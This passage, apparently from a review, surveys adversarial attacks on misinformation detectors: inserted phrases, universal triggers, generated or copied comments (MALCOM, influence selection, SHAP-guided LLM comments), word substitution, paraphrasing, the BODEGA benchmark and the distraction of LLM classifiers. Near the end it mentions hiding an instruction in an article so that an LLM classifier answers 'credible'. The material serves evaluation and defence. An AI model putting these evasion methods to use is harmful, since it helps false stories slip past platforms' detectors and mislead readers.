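Liang and colleagues report 26 successful attacks. They moved one text into each of the 13 other categories, and moved one text from each of those categories into a different one. They inserted 2.5 phrases on average, but insertion alone was enough in only six cases. In the others, they also altered or removed existing words. Each text took a person about 15 minutes. Because that person could keep trying until something worked, we cannot calculate a success rate from the 26 successes.

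The researchers checked whether the alterations changed the texts' correct labels. They gave 23 students 20 texts each, half of them altered, and asked them to classify each one and mark anything that looked tampered with. The students classified 94.2% of the original texts correctly and 94.8% of the altered ones. They marked 240 places, 12 of which matched any of the 594 real changes. These figures cover misspellings and deletions as well as insertions, so we can't tell how noticeable the insertions were on their own.

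Staying on topic here mostly took manual work. It may take more work against a topic classifier than against a misinformation classifier, because words that indicate "film" are about films and have to be worked into an entry about an aircraft, while words such as "said" and "Monday" fit into a story about anything. Language models can now do the writing, for example by adding true facts about the article's subject.

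Liang and colleagues contrast their method with an experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, also from 2017, on programs that answer questions about a passage. Jia and Liang got wrong answers from sixteen such programs by appending distracting sentences to the passages. Liang and colleagues object that these sentences tended not to fit the passage. The attack didn't require them to fit, so its success is weak evidence of what an attacker could do against a coherence check.

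### One phrase for many articles

All of these insertions were made for one particular text. A universal trigger is a fixed phrase that an attacker can add to any text. To find one, the attacker searches for the phrase t that maximises

average over training texts x of P(target label | x with t added)

Finding a trigger phrase takes work, but the attacker only does it once and can then reuse the phrase. Such a phrase is an extreme case of class-indicative text, since it has to move the classifier's score in the same direction regardless of the article's content.

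Reuse also makes a trigger easier to stop. Once a platform finds the phrase in one article, it can search for it in all the others. No single phrase can be on topic for every article, so a coherence check should have a good chance of catching it.

An attacker can partly get round this by finding a separate trigger for each topic. Le, Wang and Lee (2020), in *MALCOM*, tested this kind of trigger on detectors that use reader comments. They limited the search to words strongly associated with the article's topic (30 words for celebrity news) and put the resulting phrase in front of a real comment. The comments' topic relevance score rose from 0.585 to 0.725, but their writing quality score, based on overlap with human-written comments, fell from 0.650 to 0.545. The trigger was a string of relevant words rather than a sentence, so a check that only compares topics could miss it, while one that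 also looks at how the words fit together might catch it.

On celebrity news, the trigger succeeded 93% of the time against the detector used to find it, but only 77% of the time on average against five others.

Brown, Richardson and colleagues (2020), in *The Adversarial UFP/UFN Attack*, apply universal attacks to fake news detection. A universal false positive attack aims to get real news flagged as fake, and a universal false negative attack aims to get fake news classified as real. They report potential weaknesses in five standard classifiers, including naive Bayes and a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

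Their attacks use only feature vectors, the lists of numbers that represent articles inside a classifier, so they don't show what an attacker would have to write. Suppose the vector contains word counts and the attack requires two more uses of "said" and one fewer of "video". Inserting text can add "said" but cannot remove "video". If the vector also contains average sentence length, adding "said" twice changes that number too. An attack on vectors can therefore reveal a weakness that no insertion could exploit. Because changes to a vector have no topic, these attacks also can't show how much harder it is to fool the classifier with text that stays on topic.

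### Comments as insertions

Many fake news detectors also take reader comments as input, because responses to a story can be a clue to whether it is true. Anyone with an account can therefore add text to the detector's input without changing the article. In *CogniDir*, for example, Tong, Gong and colleagues (2025) had language models write malicious comments on unchanged articles.

In most cases the correct label stays the same, because the article is as true or false as before. The Brackwater story is still false when a comment refutes it, and a good detector should treat that comment as a reason to flag the article.

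The number of comments already present matters. One of the detectors that Le and colleagues attacked turns each comment into a vector and averages them. If there are n real comments with average vector c and the attacker adds m copies of a comment with vector a, the new average is

(n·c + m·a) / (n + m)

A newly published article has no real comments (n = 0), so a planted comment makes up the whole average. With ten real comments and four planted ones, the planted share is 4/14, or 29%. This is the same dilution effect as before, except that real comments now dilute the attacker's text. An attacker therefore has a reason to comment early, which is also when a platform most wants a verdict.

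Comments are a difficult place to check coherence. People write them quickly and informally, and many honest ones drift away from the article.

### How MALCOM writes a comment

MALCOM, the program that Le and colleagues built, generates new comments for a given article. Its generator writes one word at a time, based on the article, the words so far and random noise. The noise lets it produce different comments for the same article. Le and colleagues first trained the generator to imitate real comments, then trained it further with two additional components.

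The style module has two parts. A second network learns to tell real comments from generated ones, and the generator learns to fool it, which pushes the writing towards that of real users. The other part pulls the generated comments towards the titles of the articles. It uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, whose square is

E[k(t, t′)] + E[k(c, c′)] − 2·E[k(t, c)]

Here t and t′ are titles, c and c′ are generated comments, E is an average, and k is a similarity that is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the comments are distributed like the titles, the three averages are equal and the result is 0. A result of 0 doesn't guarantee that each comment matches its own article, so the program generates several comments per article and keeps the one whose topics are closest to the article's.

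The attack module contains a working fake news detector. It calculates how the generator should change so that the detector's prediction for the article and the new comment moves towards the label the attacker wants. The training loss is the equally weighted sum of the imitation, style, relevance and attack losses.

MALCOM's comments can be only loosely relevant to the article. For an article on why Hollywood no longer casts the actress Renée Zellweger, MALCOM produced a complaint about ruining "this season", which fits entertainment news but does not respond to anything in the headline.

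Le and colleagues compared MALCOM with simpler attacks on GossipCop and on PHEME, a collection of rumours and non-rumours about nine breaking news events. The simplest attack, CopyCat, copies a random real comment from a related training article that has the label the attacker wants. Three others modify the copied comment. HotFlip replaces a word, TextBugger introduces an error such as a misspelling, and the third attack adds the trigger phrase.

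The table gives their results for getting articles with no other comments classified as real. The last two columns are averages over five detectors that the attacker could not access.

| Attack | Topic coherence, GossipCop | Success on the known detector, GossipCop | Average on five others, GossipCop | Average on five others, PHEME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied comment (CopyCat) | 0.585 | 50% | 72% | 75% |
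| One word replaced (HotFlip) | 0.565 | 80% | 82% | 82% |
| One word altered (TextBugger) | 0.561 | 75% | 77% | 82% |
| Trigger phrase added | 0.725 | 93% | 77% | 77% |
| MALCOM without the style module | 0.659 | 99% | 92% | 93% |
| MALCOM | 0.730 | 98% | 92% | 86% |

The coherence score uses a topic model, which describes each text as a mixture of topics, to measure how similar the comment's mixture is to the article's. The formula printed in the paper is 1 minus the similarity, which would give off-topic comments high scores. This is probably a mistake, because the score went up when Le and colleagues added topic words to a comment, and again when they switched on the module meant to improve relevance.

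Le and colleagues' definition of success seems to include articles that the detector would have labelled real even without an attack. They list an unexplained "baseline" of 42% on the known detector, and MALCOM's generator reached 39% with neither extra module. The attack clearly works, but much of the 98% may be articles whose labels it didn't change. The detectors were also weak, with accuracies between 61% and 78% across the two datasets, and all of them were trained on the same data that the attacker used.

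### What relevance cost MALCOM

Comparing the last two rows of the table gives an estimate of how much staying on topic reduces the attack's success. On GossipCop, adding the style module raised coherence from 0.659 to 0.730. Success on the known detector fell by half a percentage point, and the average on the other five did not change. On PHEME, success fell more, from 100% to 97% on the known detector and from 93% to 86% on the others. The largest drop, from 87% to 76%, was on dEFEND, a detector that learns which comments and which parts of the article to consider together.

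The style module improves writing as well as relevance, so better writing may account for part of this trade-off. On GossipCop, the attack module made MALCOM's comments slightly less relevant but much more successful. Removing it raised coherence from 0.730 to 0.769 and lowered the success rate from 98% to 43%.

When Le and colleagues started from the copied comment, attacks using word replacements, misspellings and triggers succeeded 89% of the time on average. The rate was 75% when they started from the article's own title, even though the title is also on topic. The copied comments came from articles with the label the attacker wanted, so they were more likely to contain words that indicate that class.

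Le and colleagues also tested a filter that checked both spelling and topic. It removed comments that had more than one suspicious word or whose coherence with the article was more than 0.05 lower than the title's. The word replacements, the misspellings and MALCOM without its style module all lost most of their effect. The size of the drop for MALCOM without that module is unclear, because the paper gives its remaining success rate as "0.64%" but reports rates elsewhere as fractions, so it may mean 64%. The full version of MALCOM remained the most successful attack on both datasets.

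An attacker therefore needs the style module to pass a filter of this kind, but using it is a fairly small disadvantage. The filter harms honest commenters more. Real people had written all of the copied comments, yet the spelling check alone removed about a third of them. The copied comments also scored lower for coherence than MALCOM's (0.585 against 0.730), so a threshold strict enough to stop MALCOM on topic alone would also remove a large share of ordinary comments.

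On GossipCop articles with up to 20 existing comments, MALCOM succeeded at least 80% of the time with four planted comments for every ten existing ones. The trigger phrase needed one planted comment for every existing one to do as well. An attacker with a handful of accounts could match MALCOM's ratio on a story with few comments, but would need a large operation on one with thousands.

MALCOM could also get articles labelled fake. When the attacker had full access to the detector, the attack succeeded about 92% of the time on GossipCop and 95% on PHEME. In one case the detector changed its label for a real *Guardian* article after a single vague remark about someone being a conservative.

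Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks, recognised a MALCOM comment as machine-written 61% of the time and picked it out of a pair 54% of the time. Neither result was significantly better than guessing, but the first is based on only 46 answers, too few to rule out a modest ability to spot such comments. A classifier that Le and colleagues trained on the psychological and grammatical categories of the words was right 68% of the time.

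### Copying comments that real people wrote

An attacker can copy real comments to avoid sounding like a machine. *Adversarial Analysis of Fake News Detectors*, a 2022 study of dEFEND, looked for existing comments that would change dEFEND's verdict on an article. It grouped articles and comments by topic, measured the distances between them, and identified two useful types of comment, those specific to the article's topic and generic ones that would fit almost any article. In preliminary results, both types did better than CopyCat in most cases.

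Koren, Underwood and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fake News Detectors to Adversarial Attacks*, give a fuller version of the method. They define a comment's influence as the change in the detector's confidence that an article is fake when that comment is the only one present:

influence of c = s(article with c) − s(article without comments)

Suppose a detector scores a true story about a charity concert at 0.40, and at 0.25 after the comment "My sister was there and loved it" is added. The comment's influence is the change in score, −0.15. To promote a false story, the attacker collects comments with strongly negative influence from real articles, keeps either those on the false story's topic or generic ones, and adds one to the story. CopyCat doesn't use influence to select comments, so many of them have little effect.

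Koren and colleagues attacked dEFEND and two general text classifiers, TextCNN and RoBERTa, on GossipCop and PolitiFact. One comment of either sort matched or beat CopyCat and MALCOM in nearly every case, including when the attacker used a surrogate detector to choose the comment. Koren and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changes a correct label to a wrong one, which avoids the ambiguity in MALCOM's figures. TextCNN, the least accurate of the three at 69%, was the easiest to fool. dEFEND resisted better than RoBERTa, although both were more than 80% accurate without an attack.

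The experiment by Koren and colleagues comes close to measuring how much staying on topic weakens an attack. In both cases, the attacker adds one real comment chosen for its influence, and the main difference is whether the comment suits the article. Koren and colleagues found that topic-specific comments were particularly effective at getting fake news labelled real. For that purpose, staying on topic may not have weakened the attack and could even have helped, perhaps because dEFEND gives more weight to comments that relate to the article. They report the ranking without the success rates, so the size of the difference is unknown.

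Koren and colleagues also say that MALCOM-style synthetic comments can be identified with 99% accuracy, compared with the 68% that Le and colleagues reached with a simpler classifier. If that figure holds on other data, a platform could stop MALCOM by detecting machine-written text, without checking coherence. This would not work on copied comments, though a search for exact duplicates might until the attacker reworded them.

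### Comments built from an explanation

Ahmed and Spezzano (2026), in *A New Attack Surface*, combine generated and class-indicative text more directly. They use SHAP, a method developers normally use to explain a model's outputs, to find the tokens that push a detector towards "fake" or "real". They then ask a large language model to write a believable comment on the article containing some of those tokens.

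SHAP divides a model's output among the parts of its input. To find a token's share, it measures how much the output changes when the token joins a set of other tokens, and averages this over the possible orders in which the tokens could have arrived. Take a text in which only "insider" and "video" matter, with made-up scores:

| Tokens present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| "insider" only | 0.5 |
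| "video" only | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.9 |

"Insider" adds 0.3 if it is added first and 0.5 if it is added after "video", so its share is the average, 0.4. "Video" adds 0.2 if it is first and 0.4 if it is second, so its share is 0.3. Together the two shares account for the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9. In an additive classifier, order does not affect the log odds, so each word's share of the log odds depends directly on its weight. In a neural network, the shares depend on context, and a token that was influential in one article may have less effect in a new comment.

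Ahmed and Spezzano tested the comments on dEFEND, TextCNN and RoBERTa. They report higher success rates than earlier attacks that generated or copied comments, and say their comments stayed natural and relevant. The language model fits words chosen for their effect on the classifier into a sensible sentence, a task that took Liang and colleagues 15 minutes per text.

Coherence checks have the most difficulty when the attacker starts with the influential words and uses a program to write relevant sentences around them, because relevant text is then about as easy to produce as irrelevant text. However, a defender can also run SHAP to find the influential words. If tokens such as "said" and "Monday" make an article look real, the defender has found a weakness in the classifier that exists whether or not anyone adds a comment.

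## Misspelling, word substitution and rewriting

Insertion attacks leave an article's original words in place, but an attacker can also alter them. The change can range from a single letter to a rewrite of the whole article. The table shows each kind of change applied to the Brackwater story.

| What changes | Example | What stays the same | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | "insider" becomes "insidder" | The word that readers recognise | A misspelling or an unusual character |
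| Words | "video" becomes "footage" | The meaning, if the substitute is a good one | Sometimes an odd or ungrammatical phrase |
| A sentence | "The mayor knows that Brackwater's reservoir is poisoned." | The claim | Very little, unless someone has the original to compare |
| The whole article | The same story in the flat tone of a news agency | The claim and its main details | The writing habits of the person or program that rewrote it |
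| A fact | "forty times" becomes "four times" | The style and nearly all of the wording | None in the text, so only outside evidence reveals it |

None of these changes introduces a new subject, so a check for off-topic text would not detect them. A badly chosen word can still make a sentence read unnaturally, and a check on how well words fit together might detect that.

Misspellings work because a classifier only has weights for words in its training data. "Insider" adds 0.9 to the Brackwater total, but "insidder" adds nothing, so the total drops from 2.2 to 1.3. A BERT-type encoder would split the misspelled word into different fragments, which may also change the score. Some attacks use homoglyphs, which are characters that look alike but have different character codes, such as the letter l and the digit 1.

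### Why changed facts are a different test

Editing a fact can make a false story true, in which case changing the label is correct. The version of the Brackwater story that reports the clean test results is an example. Changing "forty times" to "four times" leaves the story false, because the reservoir is clean, but it gives readers a milder claim.

According to Przybyła and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues (2019) ran the first robustness experiments on misinformation detectors, making simple changes by hand. Flores and Hao's benchmark includes negations, which rarely changed a BERT classifier's label, and reversals of political parties. If a true report says that Democrats backed a bill and Republicans opposed it, swapping the parties makes the report false, so a good classifier should change its label. Swapping the parties in a false report might make it true or produce another falsehood.

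These tests measure whether a classifier's output follows the facts, not whether someone can disguise a false claim. Better training may not help a classifier that uses only wording, because the text doesn't show whether the claim is true. A reader who knew nothing about Brackwater also couldn't tell from the text whether "forty" or "four" was correct.

Automated attacks sometimes change facts by accident. In one example from Przybyła and colleagues, the input paired a claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is a 1986 film with evidence giving that date. BERT-ATTACK changed the year in the claim to 1987, and the classifier's output changed. The benchmark counted this as a success, although the evidence contradicts the altered claim.

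### A word-substitution attack step by step

Most word-substitution attacks follow the same pattern, including TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK, two widely used programs from 2020. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern in detail.

The program starts by ranking the words by influence, which it measures by blanking them out one at a time, as Liang and colleagues did:

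influence of w = o(S) − o(S with w hidden)

Here S is the text and o is the classifier's raw output for the current label, before conversion to a probability. In the Brackwater story, o is the total z, so "video" has an influence of 1.0, "insider" 0.9 and "watch" 0.8.

Next, the program proposes replacements for the most influential words. TextFooler requires each substitute to be the same part of speech as the original. BERT-ATTACK and BeamAttack get candidates from a masked language model, which is trained to fill gaps in text.

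The program then tries the candidates, keeps the one that lowers the score most, and moves on to the next word until the label changes. With made-up weights for the substitutes, the attack on the Brackwater story goes like this:

| Replacement | Change in weight | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| "video" by "footage" | 1.0 to 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.79 |
| "insider" by "employee" | 0.9 to −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
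| "watch" by "see" | 0.8 to 0 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

After three replacements the label is "credible", and the story still claims that the reservoir is poisoned.

Substitution removes a suspicious word such as "video", whereas an inserted sentence has to outweigh it. This matters for defences that rely on such words staying in the text. The retrained classifiers of Horne and colleagues apparently relied on emotional words, so replacing those words would leave the classifiers with less evidence.

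Greedy search chooses the best replacement for one word at a time, which can change more words than necessary. BeamAttack instead keeps several partly altered versions of the text. If it keeps two versions and tries six replacements in each, it produces twelve new versions per round and keeps the best two. It can also skip a word or delete it. Once it has found enough versions that change the label, it picks the one that an automatic measure rates closest in meaning to the original.

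The weak point is the choice of substitutes, because a masked language model predicts words that fit the gap but may not have the same meaning as the original. For example, "contaminated", "full" and "safe" all fit in "Brackwater's reservoir is ___". BeamAttack compares meanings only at the end, among versions that have already fooled the classifier, so if all of them have lost the original meaning, it can only pick the one closest to it.

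### BODEGA

Attacks are hard to compare when every study uses its own classifier and data. Przybyła and colleagues built a benchmark, BODEGA, to test them under the same conditions. It has four tasks:

- recognising news articles from hyperpartisan outlets
- recognising sentences that use propaganda techniques
- deciding whether evidence from Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim
- recognising Twitter threads that start with a rumour

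Each task has about 400 texts to attack. The attacked classifiers, or victims, are a BiLSTM, BERT and two sizes of Gemma (2 billion and 7 billion parameters). Przybyła and colleagues ran eight attacks against each victim on each task, once counting any change of label as a success and once counting only false material that passed as credible.

Each altered text receives a score:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

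Confusion is 1 if the label changed and 0 if it did not. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model trained to rate how close two sentences are in meaning. The benchmark matches sentences in the two versions and averages their ratings. Character similarity is

1 − d / (length of the longer text)

where d is the smallest number of single-character additions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Multiplying the three numbers means that an attack has to do well on all of them. The final result is the average over all the texts, including those where the attack failed and scored 0.

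The table shows four of the attacks on news articles, averaged over the four victims and counting any change of label.

| Attack | What it alters | Labels changed | Semantic similarity | Character similarity | BODEGA score | Queries per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | Words | 90% | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 910 |
| TextFooler | Words | 77% | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 793 |
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 33% | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 391 |
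| SCPN | The whole text | 82% | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 12 |

DeepWordBug changes, removes or reorders letters in important words. It barely affects the appearance of an article but fails two times out of three. SCPN, an older paraphrasing program, changed 82% of the labels with very few queries but scored zero. Its character similarity of 0.02 means that its output had almost nothing in common with the article, probably because the output was far shorter. The low score seems fair, but even an excellent rewrite would lose many points for using different characters.

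### What the score does to padding

Suppose an article is 2,000 characters long, about the average for BODEGA's news task. An attacker who adds p characters and changes nothing else has made exactly p edits, and the longer text has 2,000 + p characters. The character similarity is therefore

1 − p / (2,000 + p) = 2,000 / (2,000 + p)

| Change to the article | Edits | Longer text | Character similarity |
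|---|---|---|---|
| A few words replaced | 40 | 2,000 | 0.98 |
| One quarter added | 500 | 2,500 | 0.80 |
| Length doubled | 2,000 | 4,000 | 0.50 |
| Length quadrupled | 6,000 | 8,000 | 0.25 |

Suppose that doubling the length changes the label of every article, and that BLEURT gives a perfect rating of 1 because every original sentence remains. The BODEGA score is 1 × 1 × 0.50 = 0.50. BERT-ATTACK scored higher (0.56), even though it failed on one article in ten and altered some of the original sentences. The real score for padding could be lower, since Przybyła and colleagues don't specify how an added sentence with no counterpart affects the semantic rating.

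Penalising low character similarity makes sense for substitutions, because changing more characters usually leaves less of the original message, but padding leaves the whole message in place. None of the eight attacks adds whole sentences, although BAE can insert single words. A classifier's result on BODEGA is therefore weak evidence of how well it would resist insertion. A fairer test of padding would leave out character similarity and ask readers whether the article still presents the original claim as true.

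### Larger models were not always harder to fool

The table shows whether larger and more accurate models resist attacks better. It gives the score of the best attack on each victim classifier, counting only false material that passed as credible. A higher score means the classifier is more vulnerable.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma, 2 billion | Gemma, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
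| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The BiLSTM, by far the smallest model, was the easiest to fool. Among the other three, BERT was the most robust on every task except news articles, where the larger Gemma was much more robust than BERT. Przybyła and colleagues say that attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful than those on BERT, a relative difference that comes from the fact-checking task (0.52 compared with 0.41).

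The models differed in more than size. To save computing power, Przybyła and colleagues fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters in the Gemma models and stored the models' parameters with less precision, while they fine-tuned BERT in the ordinary way. The results are good evidence that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness, but they don't show that size itself makes a classifier less robust. Both Gemma models are also small by current standards.

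### When people checked the meaning

A public competition in 2024 used human judges to test BODEGA's assumption that a high similarity rating means the message is unchanged. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Six teams attacked classifiers on BODEGA's four tasks and a fifth, recognising tweets that support false claims about COVID-19. The classifiers were a BiLSTM, BERT and RoBERTa, which is a BERT-type encoder. The organisers had also trained RoBERTa on texts altered by BERT-ATTACK, and they revealed it only a week before the deadline.

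The organisers ranked the teams by average BODEGA score. They then took 100 of each team's successful attacks on RoBERTa in the fact-checking task. Two people judged whether each altered text kept the meaning of the original, and a third settled disagreements. The last column of the table is the product of the two columns before it, a rough estimate of how often each team changed the label and kept the meaning.

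| Team | Main method | Average BODEGA score, all tests | Labels changed, fact checking | Meaning kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | Words | 0.75 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | Words | 0.71 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| TurQUaz | Homoglyphs and split words | 0.49 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | Words | 0.48 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | Characters and words | 0.38 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
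| SINAI | Homoglyphs | 0.35 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

Human judges rated the two top-ranked teams worst at preserving meaning and the bottom-ranked team best. OpenFact had often changed details such as times and places. The automatic measure missed most of these changes in meaning. It gave TextTrojaners' altered texts an average semantic similarity of 0.84 and SINAI's 0.89, although only 7% of TextTrojaners' texts had kept their meaning, compared with 99% of SINAI's.

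Fact checking is an extreme case, because changing a single year or name can reverse the answer. Small changes are less likely to alter the meaning of a news article. In the original BODEGA study, Przybyła and colleagues examined the 20 highest-scoring examples per task from BERT-ATTACK's attacks on the BiLSTM. The meaning had changed seriously in only one of the news examples, compared with five in fact checking and eight in rumour detection. In 13 of the 20 news articles, the damage was limited to a few sentences that were not crucial to the story. These were the attack's best results, so typical ones are probably worse, but word substitution may still be a more serious threat to news classifiers than the competition's figures suggest.

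The 99% for homoglyphs shows that people could still understand the text. The organisers suggest that these characters deceived the judges' eyes, but the judges almost certainly noticed them because the differences were highlighted. An ordinary reader might find the odd letters suspicious, and a platform could convert many of them back to normal letters before classifying the text.

The TextTrojaners team used a method called BeamAttack. In their later paper, Fazla and colleagues claim a success rate of over 99% in the abstract but give 97.16% in the analysis. Their results for individual tests range from 80%, for rumours against BERT, to 100%. All of these figures count examples whose predicted label changed, even if their meaning changed too. Human evaluators judged that 63% of the team's examples had changed meaning and another 30% made no sense. In one altered claim, the band Rage Against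 the Machine "stopped being pants".

Some of the substitutes seem typical of one of the classifier's categories. BeamAttack introduced "facts" in 559 cases and "advertisement" in 488, and Fazla and colleagues suspect that "facts" made the classifier more likely to rate a text as factual. Nothing in the program favoured a sensible word over an absurd one that moved the score further.

### Attacks with fewer queries

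BeamAttack needed an average of 4,328 queries per news article against BERT in the competition, far more than a platform would probably allow. Two other programs are designed to use fewer queries.

*Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) presents XARELLO, which learns a particular classifier's weaknesses before attacking it. In the practice phase, XARELLO replaces words in thousands of texts and receives a reward after each replacement. The reward is 1 if the label changes, and otherwise equals how far the classifier's score moved towards a change. From these rewards, a neural network learns to predict which of 20 candidate words would be most useful at each position in a text. In the attack phase, XARELLO makes the replacements that the network predicts will be most useful.

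On fact checking against BERT, XARELLO changed 99.5% of the labels with about 7 queries per text, while BERT-ATTACK changed 77% with about 147. XARELLO's BODEGA score was 0.77, compared with 0.53 for BERT-ATTACK. On news articles, XARELLO changed only 58% of BERT's labels, while BERT-ATTACK changed 96%. A news article can fill the model's 512-token input, which gives 512 × 20 = 10,240 possible replacements at each step. XARELLO could make at most five changes in a row during practice, which was often too few to change the label of a long text and earn the full reward.

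The figure of 7 queries leaves out the practice phase. For fact checking, XARELLO went through 3,200 texts 20 times, trying 5 to 25 altered versions of each text on each pass. The classifier therefore has to score between 320,000 and 1.6 million versions. Przybyła and colleagues have in mind large, persistent organisations that gain experience over many posts, but even these would struggle to practise on that scale against a live platform. They might practise on a surrogate classifier instead.

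XARELLO also introduces spelling and grammar errors. Among 67 successful attacks on the propaganda classifier, many replaced parts of words and produced non-words, such as "hypoclipically" for "hypocritically". Others replaced emotional words with bland ones, and about half of these replacements made the sentence ungrammatical.

TREPAT, introduced in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2025), works without a practice phase. The main tests limit it to 50 queries per text, because social media platforms seem to allow between 10 and 100 posts a day. This limit rules out the usual way of ranking words, which is to hide each one in turn. For an average BODEGA news article, that takes about 314 queries before the attack has changed anything.

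TREPAT splits the article into short fragments and has a language model rephrase each one. The rephrased fragments usually contain more changes than the attack needs, so TREPAT compares them with the original and separates the individual changes. From one rephrased sentence about food prices, it extracted three changes, including "surge in" for "rise of" and "has caused" for "is resulting in". TREPAT applies the changes one by one, keeps the five most promising versions after each round, and stops when the classifier's label changes. Replacing several words together can produce more natural phrases than replacing them one at a time.

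Przybyła and colleagues report that TREPAT did better than earlier attacks when queries were limited, especially on long news articles. But the attacker needs the classifier's score after each attempt, which a platform doesn't reveal if it only removes or keeps posts. TREPAT also discards any change that only adds words, so its results, like BODEGA's, provide little evidence about insertion.

### Paraphrasing the whole text

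A much simpler approach is to have a language model paraphrase the whole text once, without feedback from the classifier. Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, measured how this affects 17 classifiers, from decision trees to fine-tuned language models. They paraphrased both real and fake items with Pegasus, a transformer model like BERT, and with models from the GPT and Llama families.

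On a set of about 10,500 real and fake items about COVID-19, all 17 classifiers did worse on the paraphrases than on the originals. BERT's F1 score fell from 0.930 to 0.922 on GPT's paraphrases, 0.902 on Llama's and 0.877 on Pegasus's. On LIAR, where the classifiers had to choose among all six grades of truthfulness, paraphrasing had no consistent effect. BERT's score there was only 0.232 on the original statements, so it could not fall much further.

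These drops are small compared with the success rates of the search-based attacks, but the figures are not directly comparable, because Das and Dodge paraphrased each item once with each model and kept the result whether or not it fooled a classifier. An attacker could generate many paraphrases and submit the one that worked best on a surrogate classifier. They could also ask the model for a particular tone, such as that of a reputable newspaper.

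Das and Dodge suggest that the classifiers made more mistakes because paraphrasing often changed a text's sentiment, even when BERTScore, another automatic measure of similarity, rated the paraphrase as very close to the original. A calmer version of the Brackwater story that still claimed the water is poisoned would be a successful disguise. But a paraphrase could also weaken "is poisoned" to "may be unsafe", which is a different claim. BERTScore may have missed such changes, since the competition showed how badly an automatic rating can miss them. Some of the lost accuracy, perhaps especially with Pegasus, may therefore come from paraphrases that no longer made the original claim.

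## Large language models as the classifier

The classifier that flagged the Brackwater story had no information about the world beyond a weight for each word. A large language model is trained on an enormous amount of text, so it may have learned facts that contradict a false claim. A reasoning model also writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

Added text could still cause a wrong answer. Unrelated text might make the model less accurate on the claim about lead. True statements around the claim might cause the model to classify the whole article as reliable, even if it would classify the claim alone as false.

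An attacker might instead hide an instruction in the article for the model to answer "credible". This is a separate problem from padding, and it also threatens retrieval systems and language models that grade other texts. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models differ greatly in how well they resist injected material.

### Unrelated text as a distraction

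Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, examined how an irrelevant sentence makes small open models less likely to answer correctly. In their main example, the model must complete "The capital of Germany is". It gives every possible next word a logit, a raw score that it then converts into a probability. The table shows how the logit of "Berlin" changes when another sentence comes first.

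| Text placed first | Relation to the question | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | Gives the answer | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Similar fact | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | Random word | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | Unrelated | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | Unrelated, longer | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | Gives a wrong answer | −2.6 |

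If the logits of the other words stay the same, a drop of 2.3 in the logit of "Berlin" divides its odds against each of them by e^2.3, or about 10. In this example, a harmless sentence about computers lowered the logit of "Berlin" nearly as much as a false one about the capital.

Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the damage to a few attention heads, the units in which a network computes attention. These heads normally attend to the question, but when the extra sentence is present, some of their attention shifts to it and they pass on less of the information that supports "Berlin". The sentence does little to suppress "Berlin" directly. This resembles the dilution of attention described earlier.

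The researchers then stopped about ten of these heads per model from attending to the added text. On four maths and question-answering tasks, this recovered 57% of the accuracy the models had lost to distractors. But the method cannot find padding, because someone has to mark the added text first. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, measured how irrelevant text distracts models during fact-checking. They gave each model a claim and the evidence needed to judge it, and asked whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim. They placed the evidence at different points in filler from the Wikipedia article about llamas, using four total lengths from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy on FEVEROUS, one of their three datasets,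 where guessing scores about 0.50. The last two columns show the best and worst results across the four lengths when the evidence was in the middle.

| Model | Claim alone | Claim and evidence | With filler, best | With filler, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
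| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

At the filler length that hurt performance most, the three smallest models did worse than they had with no evidence. Qwen3 32B's performance fell much less. Llama 3.1 70B, though more than twice as large, was less stable, and its accuracy on a set of climate claims fell from 0.84 to 0.44 in one filler condition. Most models did better when the evidence came at the very beginning or end.

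It is hard to say how this would carry over to a padded news article. Even the shortest filler was about 1,500 words, almost four times the length of an average ISOT article. But Bernardelle and colleagues gave the models the claim separately, whereas padding an article buries the claim too.

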